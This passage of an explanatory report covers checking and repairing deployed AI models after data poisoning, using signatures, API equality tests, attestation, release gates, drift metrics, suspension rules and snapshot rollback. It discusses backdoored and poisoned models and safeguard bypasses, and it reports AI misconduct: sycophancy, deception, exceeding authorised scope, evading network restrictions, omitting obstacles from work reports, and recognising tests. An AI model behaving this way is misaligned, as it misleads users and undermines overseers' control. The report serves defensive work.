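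Rebuilding only a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker changed m of the file's N blocks, the checker needs to rebuild about 3N/m of them for a 95% chance of including at least one altered block. With four million blocks, 400 of them altered, that is about 30,000 blocks. If the attacker altered only one, the checker has to rebuild 95% of the file. Checking the whole file for an exact match avoids this problem, because altering a single weight changes the hash.

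But even an exact match doesn't show that the model is safe. If v4 learned from poisoned records, a correctly quantized copy will be tainted too. In a subtler attack, someone prepares the full-precision weights so that the model behaves normally until it is quantized. The publisher then quantizes the model correctly, and an outsider who repeats the process gets exactly the same harmful file. Whoever quantizes the model could also choose the importance matrix maliciously, and the signed record would establish only which matrix they used. The provider therefore needs to run its safety and quality tests on the quantized model it intends to serve, not only on the original.

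### What signatures often leave out

A signature protects only the files it lists. The OpenSSF format lets publishers include configuration files and tokenizers, but they can still leave files out, and some of what shapes an answer may not be in the model's package.

| Part of the service | What it does | What to include in the approved record |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Arranges the conversation into the text that the model reads | Hash of the template |
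| Adapter | Adds a small set of fine-tuned weights to the base model | Hashes of the adapter and its base model |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Hash of the text, plus any parts filled in for each request |
| Sampling settings and filters | Control randomness and block some inputs or outputs | Hash of the configuration and the filter's version |
| Routing rules | Decide which server and model receive a request | Signed rules, and the version recorded with each answer |

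Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) found in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that changes to templates and configuration files could alter what users receive without changing the model's weights. This worked in every kind of deployment they studied, including models behind an API. Developers often treat these files as ordinary text that anyone on the team may edit. A provider would do better to approve the weights, templates and configuration files together as one release and require new approval whenever any of them changes.

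The chatbot Grok showed this risk publicly in May 2025, when it began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had bypassed the company's usual review and made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the version that answers posts on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

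A hash of Grok's weights would have been the same before and after the prompt change. If the servers had accepted only prompts signed by two people, one employee could not have made the change. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders read and criticise it, but they can't confirm that the servers are using the published text.

### Three faults in serving Claude

Serving can also go wrong without any unauthorised change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs these models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and tries to give users the same quality on each.

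| Fault | Cause | Period on Anthropic's own API | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some short requests went to servers configured for very long inputs | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted text | A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips made unlikely tokens probable | 25 August to 2 September | Anthropic gave no figure |
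| Lost tokens | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token | Late August to 12 September | Anthropic gave no figure |

The misrouting grew worse on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how the system spread requests among servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during the period. Some had many, because the system tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same server. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and was below 0.0004% on Google's. The risk to customers who asked for the same model by name therefore depended heavily on where they bought it.

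The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code. The third was a compiler bug that had been accidentally hidden since December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem. Engineers later fixed what they thought was the cause of that problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and thought it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

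The usual checks missed these faults for weeks. Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests and tried changes on a small group of servers first, but Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so its scores stayed close to normal. The compiler bug could spoil an answer once and then not recur when an engineer repeated the prompt. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed problems. The faults also had different symptoms on different systems, and Anthropic had no clear way to link the growing number of complaints to its recent changes.

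In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests, which it planned to run continuously on the live service, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also replaced the approximate calculation behind the third fault with an exact one that was slightly slower.

If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a provider testing for this needs about 375 independent requests for a 95% chance that at least one reaches a wrong server. The requests must come from separate sessions, because repeated messages in a single session may all reach the same server. The provider also has to recognise when an answer came from the wrong server. This is much easier if each answer's log entry identifies the server, the hardware and the hash of the configuration, since a misrouted request then shows up in the log even when its answer looks fine.

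### Testing somebody else's API

A company that only calls an API can't see any of those logs. If the model's weights are public, though, it can run its own copy and compare the answers. A language model's output is partly random, so comparing single answers reveals little. The company has to compare distributions, meaning how often each possible answer appears.

The tester sends the same prompts many times to both the API and the trusted copy, with the same settings, and measures how similar the answers are. One suitable measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

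MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the API, y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, k scores how similar two texts are, and E is the average over many pairs. If both sets come from the same distribution, the API's answers are as similar to the copy's answers as they are to each other, and the expression is close to zero.

To judge whether the discrepancy could be due to chance, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the discrepancy. Repeating this many times gives the range to expect from chance alone. If the real discrepancy is larger than 95% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the API is serving something different. The tester will wrongly reach this conclusion about 5% of the time when the API is serving the approved model.

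Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of 10 answers per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4% against altered models, so it would miss a typical alteration about a quarter of the time. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial API endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these. The test doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch, which could be, for example, a quantized copy, a different chat template or a watermark.

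Later methods get more information from each request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that requests a single token and records the probabilities the API reports for the possible tokens. By averaging these over repeated requests, the method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It requires an API that reveals the probabilities, and many don't.

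The check can be even stricter if the API's operator cooperates. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues have the operator use a random seed that the checker knows. The checker can then work out nearly every token the approved model should have picked, apart from small rounding differences. Within 300 tokens, the method separated a model quantized to 4 bits from the correct one with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

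A dishonest operator can make a substituted model much harder to detect from its answers alone. If it uses a cheaper model for only a tenth of requests, the difference between the distributions shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect it. An operator that recognises the test prompts can also send only those to the genuine model, so the tester should use prompts that resemble its normal traffic.

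When a model's weights are secret, the customer has no trusted copy to compare it with. The customer can save answers from the day it approved the service and compare later answers with them. This detects a change but can't show that the model was the right one to begin with. A customer who tests daily should lower the false-alarm rate, because a 5% rate produces about 18 false alarms a year. A 0.1% rate would produce about one every three years, but the test would miss more real changes.

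### What confidential hardware can prove to a consumer

Hardware attestation gives a consumer more direct evidence than testing the model's answers. The TEEs described earlier for recording training can also serve a model. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the signed measurements cover the startup process, the operating system and the serving program. The consumer compares these measurements with published values for the program it expects. Debugging tools that might alter the program's behaviour don't work inside the TEE.

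The consumer needs further evidence before concluding that the approved model wrote a particular answer. The serving program must hash the weights it loads and put that hash in the signed statement. The statement must also cover the system prompt, adapters and settings, or the operator could change the answers without changing anything the hardware has measured. The consumer's encrypted connection must also end inside the same TEE and use a key created there. Otherwise, an operator could present a valid statement from one machine and send the answers from another.

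As with training, the attestation helps only if someone has reviewed the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat it as optional to let consumers check the program and follow their data through it. If the model's owner doesn't offer this, the data may still be confidential, but the consumer has to take the owner's word for it. In practice, a consumer needs either the source code or an independent reviewer's report, and a way to confirm that the reviewed code produces the published measurement.

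Large models add a difficulty because most of the calculation happens on GPUs or similar chips outside the main processor. Some of these chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode and can attest to their state. Others have to be attached to the processor's TEE. A large model needs many chips, but the whitepaper doesn't address the security of the connections between them.

The consumer also has to trust the chip's maker and the cloud company. Anyone who steals the hardware's signing key can forge the statements. Even if cloud staff can't read a running TEE, they may still be able to use the administrative controls to shut it down, duplicate it or change its security policies. Outsiders can't easily verify the limits on that access, though Amazon has had a third party examine them for its Nitro system.

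Even with all this in place, the hardware would attest to v4 of the fraud model just as it would to v1. Attestation can show that a server is running weights with a particular hash, but the consumer needs the provider's lineage records to discover that v4 was trained partly on supplier S7's poisoned data.

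## Deciding whether a model may keep serving

Someone still has to decide whether to stop the service after learning that a server is running the wrong weights, or that v4 was trained on poisoned records. They usually have to decide before anyone knows how much harm the model is doing.

### Evidence, options and authority

| Evidence | What could explain it | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
| A lineage alert links the served model to suspect data | The model learned from that data, with or without harmful effects | Test the behaviour that the data could have changed, and get a replacement ready |
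| A hash doesn't match the approved one | Tampering, a failed update or an unrecorded conversion | Take the server out of use and reload the approved files |
| Inputs or outputs drift | A change in the traffic, the model or its settings | Rerun stored inputs and compare the answers |
| Users report bad answers | A fault that the tests don't cover, or a change that users dislike | Group the reports by model version and server, then try to reproduce them |
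| The model fails an evaluation | A real decline, or a fault in the test | Repeat the test on this version and the previous one |

Taking one server in a hundred offline barely disrupts the service, so a provider can do it after any unexplained hash mismatch without first finding the cause. A lineage alert is harder to act on because it affects every server at once.

The mildest response is to keep serving the model and watch it more closely. The provider can also restrict some uses. OpenAI planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Consumers need to know about such limits, or they may mistake them for faults. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers had accused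 Anthropic of "secret sabotage".

A fallback is another way of doing the same job, such as an older model, a set of simple rules or a team of human reviewers. In a rollback, the provider replaces the model with an earlier version. For the fraud model, v1 is the newest version that never learned from S7's records, so rolling back from v5 means giving up four monthly updates. If no substitute is acceptable, the remaining option is to withdraw the model and leave consumers without the service.

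A provider can roll a model back for everyone only if it hosts the model. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed the release of a downloadable model, he said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). A company that only calls an API can return to an earlier version only while the developer still offers it, so it needs a second supplier's model that it has already tested on its own tasks.

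An alert is of little use unless someone on duty has the authority to act on it. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring took 15 minutes to flag that an agent in training had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An engineer on a night shift should be able to switch to the fallback without anyone else's approval, because that step is easy to reverse. Returning a suspect model to service should require approval from a second person, preferably someone who isn't responsible for the product's revenue.

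The decision may also come from outside the company running the service. A developer can withdraw a model that other companies' services depend on, and a government can order the developer to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress since July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

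### Release gates

It is cheapest to stop a bad model before anyone relies on it. Many providers therefore put each new version through a series of gates. If the fraud company has just trained v6, it could use four:

1. **Offline tests.** The company runs v6 on stored payments whose outcomes it knows and compares the results with v5's.
2. **Shadow running.** v6 receives a copy of every live payment, but only v5's answers reach consumers. The company logs both and inspects the disagreements.
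3. **A small share of live traffic.** v6 decides 1% of payments, and the company compares the results with those of a similar group that v5 handles.
4. **Promotion.** The company raises v6's share in steps until it handles everything. It keeps v5 loaded for a while so that it can switch back within minutes.

Offline tests are quick, but they cover only what someone thought to include, and after n tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Shadow running adds real inputs that the test set lacks, but it requires running two models. It works well for a fraud score, which is a single answer to a single input. In a conversation, the user's next message responds to the old model's reply, so shadow running can't show how the conversation would have continued from the new model's reply. An agent that sends emails or makes purchases can run in shadow only if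 its tools are simulated.

Agreement between v5 and v6 is reassuring only if v5 is sound. Since v6 starts from v5's weights, both may have the same backdoor and agree on every payment that contains the trigger.

The live stage needs enough traffic to reveal a difference between the two versions. Suppose v5 handles 1% of payments wrongly and v6 handles 1.5% wrongly. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a 5% false-alarm rate, the company needs about 7,700 payments in each group. It also has to wait for the outcomes, because cardholders may take weeks to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment. Promoting v6 after two days without apparent problems would mean relying on early signs such as the number of alerts.

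Large language models go through similar stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a release first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A few days are enough to notice crashes and surges in complaints, but harm that builds up over many conversations takes longer to appear.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had passed most of its pre-release checks but made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the decision to release it.

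The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

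Offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to two versions, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions, overruling the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

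The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning good ones. A model that had learned to please people would score well in both the training and the test. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour wasn't acceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the earlier version first and that Altman expected paying users to have it later on Tuesday. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back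 GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* put the number of active users at 500 million, so many people were exposed even though OpenAI responded within days.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some releases early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

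### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to going beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done.

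According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra continued with a project without asking permission in some tests, or relied on external tools when that was unsafe. It performed worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, though The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't name the evaluations. OpenAI also faced a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorised steps to finish them.

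Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a sensible check, but the result depends on the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack. A successor could therefore match GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's test and still have a serious problem.

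OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault, so it seems to have accepted some weakness in this area in the later release.

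The same documentation reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better during the test, which makes offline results less reliable and monitoring the model's actions in real use more important.

### Drift monitoring

After promotion, a provider can watch for drift by comparing the current mix of inputs or outputs with the mix in a reference period. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI):

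PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

The provider sorts the inputs or outputs into groups. For each group, "expected" is its share in the reference period and "actual" is its share now. The index adds up the results for all groups and is zero if no share has changed.

Suppose the fraud model normally flags 10% of payments, and the share rises to 20%. The share it doesn't flag falls from 90% to 80%, so:

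PSI = (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 / 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80 / 0.90) ≈ 0.069 + 0.012 ≈ 0.08

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. However, PSI is not very sensitive to changes in rare classes. If the share of payments flagged for fraud rises from 1% to 2%, PSI is only about 0.007. A provider that followed the rule would ignore this increase, even though it would double the work of whoever reviews the alerts. The provider should set thresholds for its own service and track important rare classes separately.

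Small samples cause the opposite problem. If the provider sorts fraud scores into ten bands and looks at only 100 payments, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. With 10,000 payments, the average falls to about 0.0009. If a band is empty, the logarithm in the formula has no finite value, so analysts usually merge small bands.

For a language model, the groups could be topics, languages, ranges of answer length, or refusals and non-refusals. These groups will show a sudden rise in refusals, but not a drop in accuracy if the answers are still about the same length and on the same topics.

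Poisoning can occur without drift. If a backdoor makes v5 approve payments that contain a trigger, and criminals use it on one payment in 100,000, the share of payments v5 approves hardly changes. A tainted v5's errors can also look normal if the reference data came from v4 and v4 was tainted too, because v4 made similar errors.

Drift also occurs without poisoning. In December, honest customers buy expensive presents from unfamiliar shops, so the fraud model flags more payments. A new client, a price rise or a redesigned payment form can have the same effect.

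To narrow down the cause, the provider can save several thousand inputs with the model's answers and rerun the inputs when drift appears. The weights don't change between updates, so a fraud model should give the same answers as before. If it does, the traffic has probably changed; otherwise, someone has changed the model, its settings or the software around it. For a language model, the provider has to compare distributions of answers, as in the API tests. A rerun can miss a backdoor, so an investigator should also look at the new inputs behind the drift. For example, hundreds of payments with the same odd reference number deserve attention even if the rerun's answers all match the saved ones.

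### A simple rule for suspending a model

The following rule is an illustration, not an industry standard. Let p be the probability that the model is tainted, H the expected harm per hour if it is, and C the hourly cost of using the fallback. The provider suspends the model when:

p × H > C

Suppose S7 reports that an intruder reached some of its files before it sent D2, but nobody yet knows whether the intruder altered the payment records. The fraud company puts the probability of taint at 10%. If v5 is tainted, the company expects it to let through an extra $50,000 of fraud an hour. Switching to v1 would cost $2,000 an hour, because the older model misses some recent schemes. The expected harm from continuing is 10% of $50,000, or $5,000 an hour, which is more than the cost of switching, so the company should suspend v5.

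The value of H should account for the possibility that the poison has no effect. When investigators confirm the 2,000 poisoned records, p rises to 100%, but tests might show that the records barely affect v5's answers. If H then falls below $2,000, the company can keep v5 running while it prepares a repair.

Without a fallback, C is the cost of having no service. Suppose v1 no longer exists and leaving payments unscored would cost $20,000 an hour. The expected harm from v5 is still $5,000, so the company should keep it running. Dividing C by H gives the break-even probability, above which suspension is worthwhile.

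| Situation | Hourly cost of stopping v5 | Break-even probability | Decision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 is ready to take over | $2,000 | 4% | Suspend v5 |
| Nothing can replace v5 | $20,000 | 40% | Keep v5 running |

Restricting the model may be better than keeping it in full service or taking it out of service. Suppose payments above $1,000 would account for 80% of the extra fraud, and staff could check them by hand for $1,500 an hour. If staff caught all of that fraud, the checks would prevent an expected $4,000 of harm an hour, for a net saving of $2,500. This is clearly the best option if there is no fallback, but if v1 is available, switching to it fully saves slightly more, $3,000 an hour.

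Often nobody can estimate p confidently, because the risk depends on what an unknown attacker chose to do. The company then only needs to judge whether p could plausibly exceed the break-even value. With v1 ready, it would have to be confident that the chance of taint was below 4% to justify keeping v5, and few people could be on the day a supplier reports an intrusion. If the break-even value is 40%, a single unconfirmed report is probably too weak to justify withdrawing v5.

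If H is also unknown, a provider can't apply the rule. OpenAI faced a similar problem in August 2026, although its concern was GPT-6 Astra's abilities, not taint. The company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It did so without publishing an estimate of how likely those capabilities were. A provider can prepare for such cases by deciding in advance which findings will always trigger a stop.

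The rule also leaves out the one-off cost of switching. If moving to v1 costs $12,000 in staff time and disruption and saves $3,000 an hour, the company needs four hours to recover the cost. If investigators expect an answer within an hour, waiting may be cheaper. H also has to include harm to everyone affected, because a provider that counts only its own losses will keep a bad model running too long when the losses fall mainly on cardholders.

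### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to take it offline three days later because of an export control directive, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the US Department of Commerce. The directive barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

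The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and most customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) counts the suspension as 19 days.

The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

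Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this posed little extra danger. In the company's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in restoring its product, and the government's own assessment of the risk isn't available. Anthropic also says that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

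Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now notifies the user when a request is blocked, and the service sends only that request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, the new classifier also blocks harmless programming work more often.

None of the three cases tests how well a provider responds to data poisoning. Only the GPT-4o rollback concerned training data, because user ratings helped to shape the model. OpenAI reported no tampering with those ratings, which were authentic but turned out to be a poor guide to good behaviour. Training data played no part in the Fable 5 suspension, and the published accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra don't trace its behaviour to a dataset.

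### Stop until cleared, or serve until shown bad

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has to prove what. In 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, criticised the company's blog post about its safety history. He thought the post tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

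The best case for stopping a model until someone clears it starts with the limits of testing, because a backdoor may produce no evidence until an attacker uses it. A provider that waits for proof may therefore get it only from the victims. The provider also earns money while the model runs, which gives it a reason to find the evidence inconclusive. In the GPT-4o case, a few testers had doubts they couldn't quantify, while favourable statistics supported launching. A rule that unresolved doubts block a launch would have prevented the release.

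The best argument for keeping a model in service until someone shows it to be bad is that every model has known weaknesses. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass, and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all of the industry's new releases. It also pointed out that security staff use such abilities every day to protect their systems. Suddenly losing a service can harm the consumers who depend on it as much as its faults can. A bank without fraud scoring must either let suspicious payments through or block honest customers' cards, perhaps while they are buying food or medicine.

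Stopping the model at every alarm also gives attackers an easy way to shut it down. Criminals could send the fraud company a false report of poisoned data, wait for it to turn the model off, and then use their stolen cards.

Much of this disagreement arises from differences in the fallback. In the earlier example of backdoor scanning, about one alarm in twelve was correct, so the probability of a backdoor after an alarm is about 8%. With the fraud company's figures, that is high enough to justify switching to v1, where the break-even point is 4%, but far too low to justify turning off a service that has no replacement. A provider that keeps a clean, tested fallback can reasonably stop serving a model on weak evidence, and its consumers lose little when the alarm is false.

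The default should also differ between new and existing models. If a provider holds back v6, consumers miss only an improvement, since v5 still works, so it makes sense to withhold v6 until someone clears it. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra took nothing away from users of earlier models. For a model already in service, the provider also has to weigh the harm of stopping it, unless the possible damage from keeping it running is so severe or irreversible that it outweighs any ordinary loss of service.

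Whoever orders a stop also needs to state what would end it. OpenAI reported that it paused a large training run in the summer of 2026 and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Anthropic received an order with no explanation of the concern, so on the first day it couldn't tell its customers what would bring Fable 5 back. A business may put work on hold if it expects to lose a model for two days, but it has to start moving to another supplier if the suspension is indefinite.

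## Repairing a model after bad training data is found

Switching to a fallback limits the harm, but the provider still has to build a clean version of the model and deal with the answers that the tainted versions gave while in service.

### The repair procedure in Dell's patents

The mask-recognition patent, *Managing artificial intelligence models to identify goals of malicious attackers*, describes a complete repair procedure. Applied to the fraud model, it has seven steps:

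1. Someone notifies the provider that training data is poisoned. The notice can identify the bad records, the versions that learned from them, the period involved, the affected outputs, the consumers who received them and the source.
2. The provider finds the first version trained on the bad records, v2, and restores the snapshot of the version before it, v1.
3. It deletes the 2,000 poisoned records from its stored training data.
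4. It trains v1 on the data that v1 hasn't seen, which is the other 98,000 records in D2, followed by D3, D4 and D5. The result replaces v5.
5. It runs the new model on the inputs behind the tainted outputs to get replacement outputs.
6. It tells consumers which outputs were affected and sends them the replacements.
7. It flags supplier S7 so that the pipeline stops collecting S7's data.

The patent allows the steps to run in a different order. A provider should flag S7 first, because the next monthly batch could otherwise add more poisoned data. In step 3, the provider should keep one isolated copy of the bad records as evidence, as it would with data rejected at intake.

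This patent is US 12,489,798, granted on 2 December 2025. Its claims, which define what Dell owns, cover only a method for working out an attacker's goal from training samples spliced together from older ones. The method takes matching labels on the two source images to mean that the attacker wanted to reinforce a pattern the model had already learned, and differing labels to mean that the attacker wanted to blur one. The provider can then look for similar samples in later batches. The repair steps appear only in the patent's description, and the grant doesn't establish that they work.

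An earlier Dell patent, *System and method for managing transition between inference models* (Ezrielev, Gefen and Azaria, 2024), covers the final switch to the repaired model. It describes a model whose parts run on several machines. The old model keeps running until every part of the new one is in place. This suits a switch from v1 to the repaired model. But if the tainted v5 is still in service, keeping it running until the repair is ready may do more harm than a short interruption.

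### Full and incremental snapshots

The procedure works only if v1 still exists. A snapshot in the patent holds the weights and can also hold the training data (or a pointer to an archived copy) and a record of each output with its input, recipient and time. The provider needs the weights for step 2, the data for step 4 and the output records for steps 5 and 6. Dell, which sells backup products, also advises customers to back up a model together with its training data and parameters.

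An incremental snapshot is useless without the full one it builds on, so a provider that deletes old full snapshots to save space must first check that no later snapshot depends on them.

The space saved by incremental snapshots depends on how the provider trains the model. Ordinary training changes nearly every weight a little, so an incremental snapshot may be almost as large as a full one. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged and trains added weights, so the snapshot needs to store only those. If the added weights are 0.1% the size of a two-terabyte model, each incremental snapshot takes up about two gigabytes.

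A snapshot meant for further training may also need to include the optimiser's state, the running averages that some training programs use to decide how far to move each weight. One common optimiser keeps two such numbers per weight, so this state can take up more space than the weights. Without it, the provider can continue training from v1, but the first steps may behave differently.

How long to keep snapshots depends on how long bad data can go unnoticed. A provider that keeps only its last six monthly snapshots and discovers the bad data after eight months has no clean version left. Keeping fewer snapshots over a longer period reduces this risk but requires more retraining during a repair. If the fraud company had saved only v0 and v3, for example, it would have to restore v0 and train on 498,000 records, because v3 is tainted.

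Dell also recommends checking whether the backup policy for training data meets the organisation's recovery point objective, which is how much data it can tolerate losing, and its recovery time objective, which is how long it can take to recover. For the fraud model, the first could be the number of monthly updates the company can tolerate losing, and the second could be the number of hours it can rely on a fallback.

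### What it costs to repair v5

Retraining time depends mainly on how many records the model has to learn from again. This table assumes that training takes three hours per 100,000 records and that each update uses only new records.

| Repair | Records to train on | Share of full retraining | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch without the 2,000 poisoned records | 1,498,000 | 100% | 45 hours |
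| Restore v1 and retrain without the 2,000 | 398,000 | 27% | 12 hours |
| Restore v1 and retrain without any of S7's records | 360,000 | 24% | 11 hours |
| Serve v1 as it stands | 0 | 0% | None |

If serving v1 as the fallback costs $2,000 an hour in missed fraud, the total would be $90,000 for 45 hours of retraining and $24,000 for 12 hours. Serving v1 permanently requires no training, but it loses four monthly updates and costs $48,000 a day, so it makes more sense to use v1 only until the repair is finished.

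Dropping all of S7's records saves another hour or so and, more importantly, protects against poison that nobody has found yet, since the other 38,000 records came from the same supplier. But some of those records may be the only examples of a particular kind of fraud. The company could train both versions from v1 and compare them on trusted test payments, which would still take less computing than starting from scratch.

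Many providers mix old records into each update so the model doesn't forget what it learned. The repair then takes longer, and the provider must remove the 2,000 records from every later batch that reused them. The repaired versions also need new tests and approvals. The new v5 lacks the poison but also differs from the old v5 in other ways, because the updates on D3, D4 and D5 started from different weights.

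If the poisoned data is in D0, no snapshot helps, because every version, including v1, was trained on it. The company has to retrain from scratch on 1,498,000 records and has no clean version to serve in the meantime.

Going back to an earlier snapshot usually saves little training when the bad data is in a large language model's pretraining text. Souly and colleagues placed their 250 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. On average, the first of these would come up about 0.4% of the way through training, so the last clean snapshot would save almost nothing. Snapshots are much more useful if the bad data arrived during fine-tuning, because the provider can restore the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages.

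### Reverting only part of the way

Two Dell filings concern whether to remove all the poison or only some of it. Prosecution Insights' *System and method for management of inference models through reversion* reproduces the main claim of each.

In the granted patent, US 12,306,936, the system calculates the cost of removing the influence of all the poisoned data, then the cost of removing the influence of only a portion the user selects. In the pending application, 18/193,805, the system compares the costs of returning to an uncompromised state and to a partly compromised one. A screen shows earlier versions along a bar, and dependent claims add estimates of the computing cost and time for each.

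The examiner rejected the application on 28 January 2026 as an abstract idea and an obvious combination of earlier work on trained models, database restoration and estimates of restoration time. The rejection wasn't final, and Dell replied on 22 April. The rejection doesn't affect the granted patent.

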